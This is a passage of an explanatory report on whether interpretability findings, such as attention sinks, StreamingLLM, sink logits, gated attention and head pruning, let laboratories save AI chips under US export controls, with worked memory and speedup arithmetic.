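# Can interpretability research help a country get around limits on AI chips?

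## What do the chip controls restrict, and what would count as a way around them?

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. Chinese laboratories have still produced strong models, partly by getting more work out of each chip. Interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained AI model do and how they do it, may be one source of such savings. Researchers have found parts of a model that do almost nothing and a few numbers that have a disproportionately large effect on its output. Engineers have used some of these findings to reduce the computing resources that models need to run.

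How much that could help a country unable to buy the chips it wants depends on what the controls make scarce and what a model needs from a chip.

### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, gives its chip thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A data-centre chip falls into the strictest class if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip also has high performance for its area. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, lists Huawei's Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per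 second, both of which give a score of 8,000.

Chips that need a licence can still be exported if the bureau grants one. Since January 2026 it has judged some applications for China case by case, where it used to presume refusal. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), this applies to chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory, such as Nvidia's H200.

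The controls also restrict what China can use to make its own chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the sale to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on more chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip.

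Renting chips became harder on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12,000,000 points of combined processing performance. About 570 chips at January's performance ceiling would reach that figure.

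None of these rules stops a laboratory from using the chips it already has more efficiently. The November rule even removed the control category that a January 2025 rule had created for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. So smuggling and shell companies are ways around the controls in the ordinary sense, while greater efficiency reduces the number of chips a job takes without breaking any rule.

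### What runs short

The thresholds count operations, so arithmetic is the obvious thing to run short of. A chip must also hold the model in memory and move the model's numbers from there to the arithmetic units. It can run short of memory capacity or bandwidth (the speed of that movement) while it still has arithmetic to spare.

Nvidia's H20 chip was slow at training models but fast at running them. Nvidia designed it for China after the bureau tightened the thresholds in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as an H100 that has fewer cores but keeps its fast memory. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the H20 ran models 20 per cent faster than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China at all. IFP proposed that the bureau add memory bandwidth to the quantities it controls, and January's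 ceiling includes a limit on bandwidth.

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips, ahead of the processors. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Laboratories also need chips for experiments. A team tests many small models before it settles on the design of a large one, and most of the ideas fail. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer of these trials, so it will also find fewer ways to save chips.

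### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The model's software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a correction to every vector and adds it. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" may indicate that the text is about a river. The model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

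Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

Each layer computes attention in parallel units called heads, perhaps 64 of them. For each token, a head multiplies the token's long vector by matrices learned in training to get three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including it. For each comparison, it takes the dot product of the query and the key (multiplying them number by number and adding up the results), then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. This gives one score per token.

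A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(score *i*) / sum of exp(score *j*) over all available tokens *j*

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and the layer combines the results of all its heads into its correction.

A head's attention weights always add up to one, and none is ever exactly zero, so the head must spread its full attention over the available tokens even when none of them is relevant. Much of the connection between attention and efficiency stems from this constraint.

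The feed-forward part is simpler. It multiplies a token's vector by a large matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function to each number in the result (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In most models, these two matrices hold the majority of the parameters, also called weights, which are set during training.

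To train a model, developers have it predict each next token in an existing text, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. Because the whole text is known in advance, the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference, which is running the finished model for users, takes about two.

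Inference has two stages, prefill and decode, which place different demands on a chip. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, as in training. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

### Where the memory goes

When the model writes the thousandth token of a text, every attention head uses the keys and values of the 999 tokens before it. Recomputing them for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token.

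Its size is easy to work out. Take a model in which each layer has 8 key-value heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, and let each number take up 2 bytes. (Many current models have several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which is why the number of key-value heads can be much smaller than the number of heads.) One token then needs

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer,

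where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the bytes. With 60 layers that makes 245,760 bytes per token, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte for a fragment of a word. A text of one million tokens, which might be a large code base or the record of an AI agent's long working session, takes up about 246 gigabytes.

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA. The cache for this one text would fill most of the memory on two H200s, and the model itself would need more. If each of the 64 attention heads per layer had its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large.

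Engineers can try to reduce each factor in that multiplication. They can keep fewer tokens or heads, use fewer bytes for each number, or let some layers do without a full cache. Which of these changes a model can undergo and still perform well depends on its internals, so this is where interpretability has had its best opportunity to help.

Memory bandwidth matters as well as capacity, because the chip has to read the cache of keys and values again for every token it writes. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up 24.6 gigabytes. An H200, which reads 4.8 terabytes per second, takes about 5 milliseconds to read it once. A chip with a third of that bandwidth takes about 15 milliseconds, no matter how fast it does arithmetic.

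Reading the model's parameters also limits the speed of decode. The Ascend 950DT, one of two versions of Huawei's current chip, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 4 terabytes per second, so it can do 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each parameter is one byte, writing a token for a single user takes only two operations per byte, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. In prefill, by contrast, the chip reads a parameter once and applies it to thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

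Operators reduce the problem by processing many users' requests in one batch, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Users can share cache reads in this way only where their conversations open with the same text. Beyond that, each conversation has its own keys and values, so the amount to read grows with the number of users.

Huawei has designed its hardware around this split between prefill and decode. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) announced that the company would package the same processor with two different memories. The 950PR, for prefill, uses cheaper, slower memory, which Epoch AI puts at 128 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, for decode and training, has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI interprets the arrangement as a way to save scarce high-bandwidth memory for the work that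 needs it most. A method that shrinks the KV cache reduces the need for this memory, which is what Huawei finds hardest to get.

There are signs that China's chip shortage has limited running models more than training them. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid interface after releasing its R1 model in January 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. The same article cites press reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been unused, many of them in badly run data centres, so poor management may have caused some of the shortage at that time.

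IFP points out that laboratories now use inference to build models as well as to serve customers. Existing models write training material, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. More efficient decode reduces the compute needed for both.

### What counts as interpretability

People use "a way around" the chip controls in both a narrow and a broad sense, and the answer to this report's question depends a good deal on which one is meant.

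In the narrow sense, interpretability is research done to understand models. The researcher wants to know, say, how a model does arithmetic or what a certain attention head contributes, and would regard the answer as a result even if nobody could use it. In the broad sense, interpretability is any inspection of a model's internals, whatever the purpose. For example, an engineer might find that a model produces nonsense after its numbers have been rounded, plot those numbers layer by layer, and discover a few extremely large ones. This work is interpretability only in the broad sense, because the engineer was debugging.

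The broad sense makes it too easy to credit interpretability with nearly everything. Almost any method for shrinking a finished model involves measuring something in it, if only to see which parameters are close to zero. If that is enough, "interpretability helps with efficiency" is true more or less by definition. The narrow sense can exclude too much, such as a careful and revealing study of attention, merely because the study was also meant to save memory. Plenty of work aims both to understand models and to make them more efficient, and the two aims can't be sharply separated.

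Still, the difference between routine inspection and interpretability research matters in practice, because every competent engineering team already does routine inspection. If the savings come from that inspection, a country would gain little by funding more interpretability research, and having less of the research to read would hardly set its rivals back.

### How much a method owes to it

Efficiency methods draw on interpretability research to different degrees. Suppose, for example, that researchers publish a finding that a quarter of the attention heads in a certain family of models duplicate the work of others.

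One company uses the researchers' procedure to find the duplicates and deletes them. Its method is *derived* from interpretability because, without the earlier finding, the company would not have known what to remove.

Another company reads the paper, concludes that models have more heads than they need, and trains a new model with fewer. This method is *motivated* by interpretability. The company cites the finding as a reason, and may well be sincere, but the new model would work just as well if the finding were wrong. Somebody could also have found the same design by trying smaller numbers of heads.

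A third had been deleting heads for a year because it had noticed that test scores held up, and it learns from the paper why they did. Its method is *explained afterwards*. Medicine has many similar cases. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A late explanation can still be useful, since it may show where the method will fail or how to improve it, but it did not produce the original saving.

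And many methods owe interpretability nothing at all, such as software that schedules the traffic between chips more cleverly.

A finding that appeared after a method cannot have inspired it, unless the finding had been circulating informally. It also helps to check whether the method uses the finding. If the designers could remove every mention of the model's internals and still write the same code, the method was not derived from the finding. It is harder to tell whether a finding motivated a method. The introduction to a technical paper is a tidy account written after the work was done, and it may cite an interesting finding that had no influence on the method. Engineers may also act on something that everybody in the field half knows, and cite no one.

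How much a method depends on interpretability research is a separate question from how broadly "interpretability" is defined. A method could come entirely from an inspection that counts as interpretability only in the broad sense, and this is a serious possibility for the rounding of numbers.

### How to measure a saving

Papers on efficiency report their gains in units that do not convert into one another at any fixed rate.

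Some papers report memory saved, such as a KV cache reduced to a quarter of its former size. Others report speed, which can mean how fast one user's answer appears or how many tokens per second a chip produces for all its users together. For training, the most informative figure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one's result. If the old method takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a given quality and the new one takes 10²⁴, the multiplier is 3. For that job, a laboratory short of chips is in the same position as if it had three times as many.

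A multiplier is only as reliable as the comparison behind it, and almost any method looks impressive next to an outdated one. A gain measured in small models may shrink or grow in large ones. "The same result" usually means the same score on particular tests, which may miss whatever the more efficient method has made worse.

The benefit of saving memory depends on how many users a chip serves and how long their texts are. Suppose an H200 holds 80 gigabytes of parameters, which leaves 61 gigabytes free, and each user has a text of 100,000 tokens. Each text needs a 24.6-gigabyte cache, so the chip has room for two users. If each cache were half the size, it would have room for four. In both cases the chip reads about 129 gigabytes for each round of new tokens, which takes about 27 milliseconds. Halving the cache therefore doubles the chip's total output, while each user still gets about 37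 tokens per second. With only one user and a text of 1,000 tokens, the cache takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, compared with 80 gigabytes for the parameters, so halving it makes no noticeable difference.

The general rule for a saving that affects only part of the cost is known in computing as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a part makes up a fraction *f* of the total cost, and a new method makes that part *s* times cheaper, the overall gain is

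1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

A paper may accurately report "2.5 times faster attention" even though the model's total running time falls by less than a fifth. If attention takes 30 per cent of that time, the speedup cuts the total to 0.7 + 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.82 of what it was, so the model runs 1 / 0.82, or about 1.22, times as fast. Even if attention took no time, the model would run only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

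This is one reason the headline figures from several papers can't simply be multiplied. Suppose a second method halves another part of the cost that makes up half of the total. The new cost is 0.2 for what neither method touches, plus 0.12 for the first method's part and 0.25 for the second's, or 0.57 of the original. The overall gain is about 1.75, compared with the 5 that multiplying 2.5 by 2 would give. If both methods apply to the same 30 per cent, the gain is at most about 1.32.

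That last figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the two methods do not interfere with each other, and they often do. Methods for shrinking a model all rely on its redundancy. Once one method has discarded the least important half of the cache, the remaining half contains less that a second method could round off or discard without harm. Small losses of quality can also compound, so two methods that each lower a test score by half a point may lower it by three points together. The only safe figure for a combination is one measured on that combination, with the same model and the same kind of work that the laboratory intends to do.

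## What are attention sinks, and how much has understanding them saved?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a model's attention even though it carries little information. In most language models, the sink is the first token of the text, whatever it is. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have built models whose attention handles sinks in a new way, so sinks are a good test case for how much a finding about a model's internals can save.

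### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Many attention heads perform a narrow function, such as linking the object of a sentence to its verb. Most tokens have no such link, but the head's attention weights must still add up to one. If the head spread them evenly, it would add the average of all the earlier value vectors to the current token, and that average is mostly noise.

Models learn a way around this during training. One token gets a key that scores highly against almost any query and a value vector that contributes almost nothing. When a head has no relevant information to retrieve, it puts nearly all its weight on that token and barely changes the current vector. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while a token in the middle of the text can't be attended to by the tokens before it.

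### The "no-op" in BERT

Researchers described this behaviour four years before it had its present name. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Google model that reads a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded how each of its 144 attention heads distributed its attention. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of each piece of text. A passage of 128 tokens contains two separators, so an even spread would have given them about one sixty-fourth of the attention.

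When heads processed the separator, more than 90 per cent of their attention went to the two separators. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If it did, heads processing the separator should attend broadly across the passage to gather that summary.

Clark and colleagues preferred the idea that the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs and picked the right word 86.8 per cent of the time. When the current word was not a noun, the head had no object to link and mostly attended to the separator.

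They also measured how much BERT's prediction error would change if a given attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where the separator starts to attract so much attention, slightly changing the attention to it had very little effect. A head could attend to the separator more or less without much altering BERT's output, as expected of a no-op.

This was interpretability in the narrow sense. Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, and they noticed the unusual attention to the separator along the way.

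### Why a sliding window fails

The finding that engineers later used came from a practical problem. In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, had to find a way for a chatbot to carry on a conversation longer than the texts it had trained on. Xiao describes this work in *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, published in 2025 by MIT HAN Lab, which specialises in efficient AI computing.

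A simple way to limit the size of the KV cache is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of only the latest tokens, such as the last 1,024, and evicts the oldest whenever a new one arrives. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that the model's predictions get far worse as soon as the first tokens leave the window. The paper measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Meta's Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a plain window and 5.40 when the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

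The arithmetic of softmax explains why a few old tokens can matter so much. Take a head with 1,024 tokens in its cache, and suppose that the first token scores 10 and the other 1,023 score 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the first token's weight is

22,026 / (22,026 + 1,023) = 0.956,

and the others share the remaining 0.044. Now the software evicts the first token. The other scores stay the same, but their weights must add up to one again, so each becomes more than 22 times as large. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds the average of 1,023 irrelevant value vectors at full strength. In Llama-2-7B, nearly all heads above the bottom two layers rely on the first token in this way, so they all go wrong together.

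The first four tokens of a book mattered because of their position rather than their meaning. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, hardly worse than with the real words.

How many initial tokens a model needs, and how badly it does without them, varies a good deal. These are the perplexities that Xiao and colleagues measured on long books with different numbers of initial tokens in the cache:

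| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Three of these four models recovered fully with one sink, and only Llama-2-7B needed four, though the usual summary is that a model needs about four. Xiao and colleagues think that models use several sinks when their training texts had no consistent first token. For Llama-2, Meta put a start marker before each paragraph but then cut the text into chunks, so most chunks began with a random word.

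### What StreamingLLM does

Xiao and colleagues called their repair StreamingLLM. It changes only how the software manages the cache, so it works on a finished model without any retraining:

1. The software keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens for as long as the conversation lasts.
2. It also keeps those of the most recent tokens, and evicts the oldest of these when a new one arrives.
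3. It numbers the tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is working on token 9, the software treats them as positions 0 to 7. The model therefore never has to handle a longer distance than it met in training. For models that encode position by rotating the keys, the software stores the keys unrotated and applies the rotation afresh at each step.

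With this change, models from the Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens. Xiao and colleagues also fed chat models a continuous stream of school science questions. The largest, Llama-2-70B, answered 91.37 per cent of the easier ones correctly, against 91.29 per cent when given each question separately. With a plain sliding window, it answered 0.12 per cent correctly.

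The paper's best-known result, a speedup of up to 22.2 times, is easy to misread because Xiao and colleagues compared StreamingLLM with a very wasteful method, a sliding window that the model recomputes at every step. For each new token, this method discards the stored keys and values and processes the whole window again. That preserves quality, because the oldest token in the window becomes the first token of a fresh text and can serve as a sink. But doubling the window roughly quadruples the attention computation for each new token, whereas with StreamingLLM it only doubles.

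The baseline was reasonable for the paper, since no other method at the time gave acceptable results on endless text. But ordinary serving software reuses the keys and values in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. StreamingLLM is no faster than a plain sliding window and uses the same amount of memory. Its advantage is that the model still works. Installing it would therefore not let someone running a normal chatbot use 22 times fewer chips.

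StreamingLLM uses far less memory than keeping the full cache. In the model with 60 layers described earlier, the full cache for a text of one million tokens takes up 246 gigabytes, while StreamingLLM with room for 1,024 tokens would take up about a quarter of a gigabyte. However, the model loses the other 999,000 tokens. If a user mentions an allergy at the start of a long conversation and asks for a recipe at the end, the model has no access to the warning. Xiao and colleagues state that their method doesn't improve a model's memory of long texts.

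Their tests were not designed to reveal this loss. Each science question was complete in itself, and in another test, which ran to 120,000 tokens, the answer was always 20 lines back. Perplexity on novels is also a weak test of the loss, since the next word usually depends on the last page or so. An AI agent working through a large code base is more exposed, because it may need a function it read hours earlier. The problem that StreamingLLM solved has also become less pressing. Llama-2 trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's V4 models can handle a million tokens without exceeding the length they were trained on.

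The method did spread quickly. Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA each added it to their software between October 2023 and January 2024, according to MIT HAN Lab. It suits programs that run all day and rarely need input from hours earlier, such as voice assistants and live transcribers.

StreamingLLM counts as derived from a finding about internals. Xiao and colleagues plotted Llama-2's attention, saw which tokens it went to, and wrote software that keeps those tokens in the cache. But they made the finding themselves, while trying to repair a broken cache. Their paper doesn't cite Clark and colleagues' work on BERT, and Xiao pointed out the connection in the later account. That work, the one piece of pure interpretability in this history, therefore seems to have had no part in the invention. An engineer could also have found the method without any theory, since the collapse came exactly when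 the first tokens left the cache.

### When sinks emerge

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether softmax causes attention sinks. The researchers trained many models under different conditions and found sinks even in small ones. The sinks appear during training, once a model has learned effectively from enough data, and their position depends on the training data and on how the developers define the prediction error. The researchers then replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so that the weights no longer had to add up to a fixed total. No sinks formed in models of up to one billion parameters.

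That experiment is better evidence than any attention plot because it removes the supposed cause and the effect disappears. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that these models need sinks for tasks in which they must respond only when a certain trigger is present.

Sinks may also be useful. According to the MIT HAN Lab account, Barbero and colleagues argue that without sinks, a deep model would blend its tokens together layer after layer until they became indistinguishable. A head that directs its attention to a sink keeps the tokens distinct. In Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than those in StreamingLLM's tests, 80 per cent of heads have sinks.

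So attention heads need a way to do nothing, and ordinary models learn to use the first token for this. A developer training a new model can build in a mechanism for it instead.

### A sink built into the softmax

In a 2023 essay, Evan Miller proposed a simple version that adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. The weights can then add up to less than one, or to almost zero if every score is far below zero.

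Xiao and colleagues tried this on a model of 160 million parameters and compared it with an ordinary model and one trained with a special sink token at the start of every text. The sink token worked best. With that one token and 1,023 recent ones in the cache, perplexity was 18.01, while the ordinary model needed at least two initial tokens to reach 18.05. Miller's version still depended on the initial tokens and had a perplexity of 19.90 with only one of them. This is probably because a fixed 1 is too small. If 1,000 tokens all score about zero, it makes up only about a thousandth of the total.

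OpenAI let its two gpt-oss models, which it released for anyone to download in August 2025, learn the size of the extra term. According to MIT HAN Lab, the models have one learned number per attention head, and OpenAI credits StreamingLLM for the idea in its documentation.

DeepSeek adopted the same device in its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the formula and credits both OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues. Each head has a "sink logit", a learned score that belongs to no token:

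weight of token *i* = exp(score *i*) / (exp(sink logit) + sum of exp(score *j*) over all available tokens *j*)

In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 became weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with a denominator of 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11. If the head has learned a sink logit of 5, the denominator also includes exp(5) = 148.41. This raises it to 159.52, and the weights fall to 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. They sum to about 0.07, so the head adds very little to the current token.

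When a token strongly matches what the head responds to, the sink term barely reduces that token's weight. If the first score is 9 instead of 2, the first token's weight is 0.9995 without the sink term and 0.98 with it.

The term adds almost no overhead. A model with 40 layers of 64 heads needs 2,560 extra numbers and no extra token in the cache. The term is less flexible than the special sink token, whose key can match some queries better than others, but it doesn't require changing the training texts.

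How much it saves is harder to establish. DeepSeek describes the sink term under the heading "Other Details" and gives no measurement of its effect. When DeepSeek explains why V4 is more efficient to run, it lists several reasons, gives most of the credit to compressing the cache and attending to a selection of it, and doesn't mention the sink term.

The term may still help make this lower-compute attention possible. In one of V4's two kinds of attention layer, each query reads a limited selection of compressed cache entries and a short window of recent tokens. These may not include the first token, and a plain sliding window fails when the first token is missing. A sink logit is available whichever entries are selected. But V4 trained with its selective attention and might have learned some other way for a head to do nothing, so only a comparison between models with and without the term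 could show whether it helps. DeepSeek says only that the term lets a head's total attention fall below one, even close to zero.

The company probably kept the sink term in its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the new architecture without mentioning the term, and attributes the model's smaller cache to sharing between layers and to 4-bit storage. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on vLLM's open-source software, lists six differences from V4, and removing the sink term isn't one of them. This evidence is indirect, but a developer who had dropped part of the attention formula would normally say so.

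The model HY V4 also combines a learned sink for each head with selective attention. vLLM's *flashmla_sparse* describes a module written specifically for HY V4, because vLLM's shared code would have ignored the sink without warning.

The evidence that interpretability research led to a technique is stronger for the sink logit than for anything else in this history. Its only purpose is to give an attention head somewhere to put unwanted attention, so it would make no sense to someone who didn't know that heads need this. OpenAI and DeepSeek both name their source for the idea. But DeepSeek claims no saving from it. MIT HAN Lab speculates that OpenAI's version helps the gpt-oss models to store their weights in 4 bits, which would save memory, but gives no figure.

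### Alibaba's gate

A sink term scales down a head's output. In the example, it multiplied all three weights by 0.07. In general, the factor is *S* / (*S* + exp(sink logit)), where *S* is the sum of exp(score *j*) over the available tokens.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further and argues that sinks turn the heads of a layer into a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the parts. This would explain why, in many models, the same few heads contribute most of the layer's output.

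The volume control can also be explicit. Alibaba's Qwen team studied a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × sigmoid(*x* × *W*)

Here *x* is the current token's vector, *W* is a learned matrix, and sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 reduces the head's output for that token to almost nothing, so the head no longer needs a sink to do this.

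Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of gated attention, which differed in where the gate sits, whether heads share it and which function it uses. They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, and smaller models with 1.7 billion. The gate worked best directly after each head's weighted sum of values. In the larger model, a gate there reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 per cent to 4.8 per cent, and perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate slowed the model by less than 2 per cent.

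This version of the gate added 201 million parameters, which alone might have explained the improvement. Qiu and colleagues tested this by using the same number of parameters for extra attention heads instead, which lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A smaller gate, with a single number per head and 1.6 million parameters in total, lowered it to 5.792.

The team gives no compute multiplier, but its smaller models allow a rough estimate. The models with and without the gate are comparable in size, because the team narrowed the feed-forward part to make room for the gate. After training on 400 billion tokens, perplexity was 7.499 without the gate and 7.404 with it. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it was 6.180 and 6.130. If each doubling of the training data between those two points reduced the ungated model's error (the logarithm of its perplexity) by the same amount, the gate was worth about 15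 per cent more data at 400 billion tokens and about 10 per cent more at 3.5 trillion, a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.15. The team changed the learning rate and batch size between the two runs, so this is only an indication. In a deeper model trained with larger batches, the gate reduced the error by nearly three times as much.

The gate had two other benefits that are harder to put into one number. It made training more stable, so the team could use learning rates at which the ungated model got worse or failed altogether. The gated model also performed better when the team extended it to longer texts than it had trained on. At 128,000 tokens it scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-text skills, while the ungated model scored 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, the two scored almost the same, at 79.8 and 79.5. Sinks seem to do little harm within the length a model was trained for.

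Alibaba has since used the gate in its Qwen3-Next model. No other technique in this history has a measured gain that a developer would get in ordinary use, so it matters whether the team got the idea from work on attention sinks.

Qiu and colleagues' own account suggests that their work did not start from attention sinks. They begin with two existing designs, one of them DeepSeek's, that combined gates with other changes to attention, and nobody had separated the effects. When the team reduced the other design, Switch Heads, to a single expert, the gate had nothing left to choose between, yet most of the benefit remained. They then decided to study gates by themselves. They discuss sinks later in the paper, when they examine why the best gate works.

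The results support this, because much of the gain doesn't depend on removing the sink. In one variant the gate could fall only to 0.5, so it could never shut off a head's output. The first token kept 45.1 per cent of the attention, almost as much as in the ungated model, but perplexity still fell to 5.900, nearly half of the full improvement. When the team gated the values before the head added them up, the first token kept 29.7 per cent, and the model got more than three quarters of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to an effect unrelated to sinks. A layer normally has no nonlinear step between its value matrix and its output matrix, so the two together can do no more than one simpler matrix, and the gate adds such a step.

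For Alibaba's gate, the sink finding is mostly an explanation that came afterwards. It still has some practical use. It gives a reason why the gated model extends better to long texts, and it led the team to check for extreme values inside the model, which the gate also reduced.

An earlier gate has a better claim to have come from understanding attention heads. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort added it in a 2023 paper subtitled "Removing outliers by helping attention heads do nothing", because they understood that heads need a way to do nothing. Their aim was to let models run on low-precision numbers. Qiu and colleagues name this paper as the work closest to their own. Two years after it, their team at Alibaba showed on much larger models that a gate was worth having for other reasons.

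## How much can be saved by finding heads, layers and cached text that a model does not need?

When a head puts nearly all its attention on a sink, it adds almost nothing to the current token, but the chip still does the head's arithmetic and stores its keys and values. If a head does this most of the time, engineers could delete it and save the work. They could also delete layers that barely change the vectors passing through them, or cached tokens that no head will use again. This is called pruning, and it works on models that are already trained, so a laboratory can prune any model whose weights it has, including one trained elsewhere.

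### Deleting attention heads

Two papers from May 2019 showed how many heads can be removed from a model. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads one at a time in a trained translation model. Of the 96 heads in one part of the model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and 4 of those 8 had been making the translations worse.

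Removing many heads together is riskier, because two heads may do the same job, so the model can lose either one but not both. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much the model's error changes when each head's output changes slightly, then removed the lowest-ranked first. They could remove 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's without noticeable harm. When they removed more, quality fell sharply.

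Removing half of BERT's heads, which is more than it could safely lose, let it process 17.5 per cent more examples per second in large batches and about 2 per cent more when processing one at a time. Amdahl's law explains most of why the gain was modest. Attention held about a third of the model's parameters, so if running time is proportional to parameters, halving the heads can make the model at most 1.2 times as fast.

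*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined the 48 heads that a translation model uses to read its source sentence, and found three roles among the important ones. Some heads attend to the neighbouring word, some to a grammatically related word, and one in the first layer to the rarest words in the sentence. The researchers then put a gate on every head and continued training with a penalty for each gate that stayed open. An English-Russian model lost 38 of the 48 heads, and its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15.

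Heads with a recognisable role were pruned last, which is good evidence that the roles are real. But the roles were not used to choose which heads to delete, since training closed the gates. In preliminary experiments, pruning a trained model also gave slightly better translations than training one with few heads from the start. The extra heads seem to help during training, so this kind of pruning does not reduce the compute needed for training.

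For newer language models, attention sinks offer a simple way to choose which heads to remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a head that mostly attends to the first token keeps accuracy close to normal, while removing other heads has less predictable effects and sometimes lowers accuracy. The rule is reliable in the deeper layers, but its reliability in the early layers depends on the model. Unlike the gates, it follows directly from a finding about what heads do.

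Deleting heads does little to shrink the KV cache in these models, though. If eight heads share one set of keys and values, the software can discard the set only when all eight have been deleted. Deleting half the heads at random would free about one set in 256. To save memory on long texts, engineers needed a way to keep the heads and store less for each.

### Heads that search the whole text

StreamingLLM discards the middle of a long text for every head. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that only a few heads need the middle.

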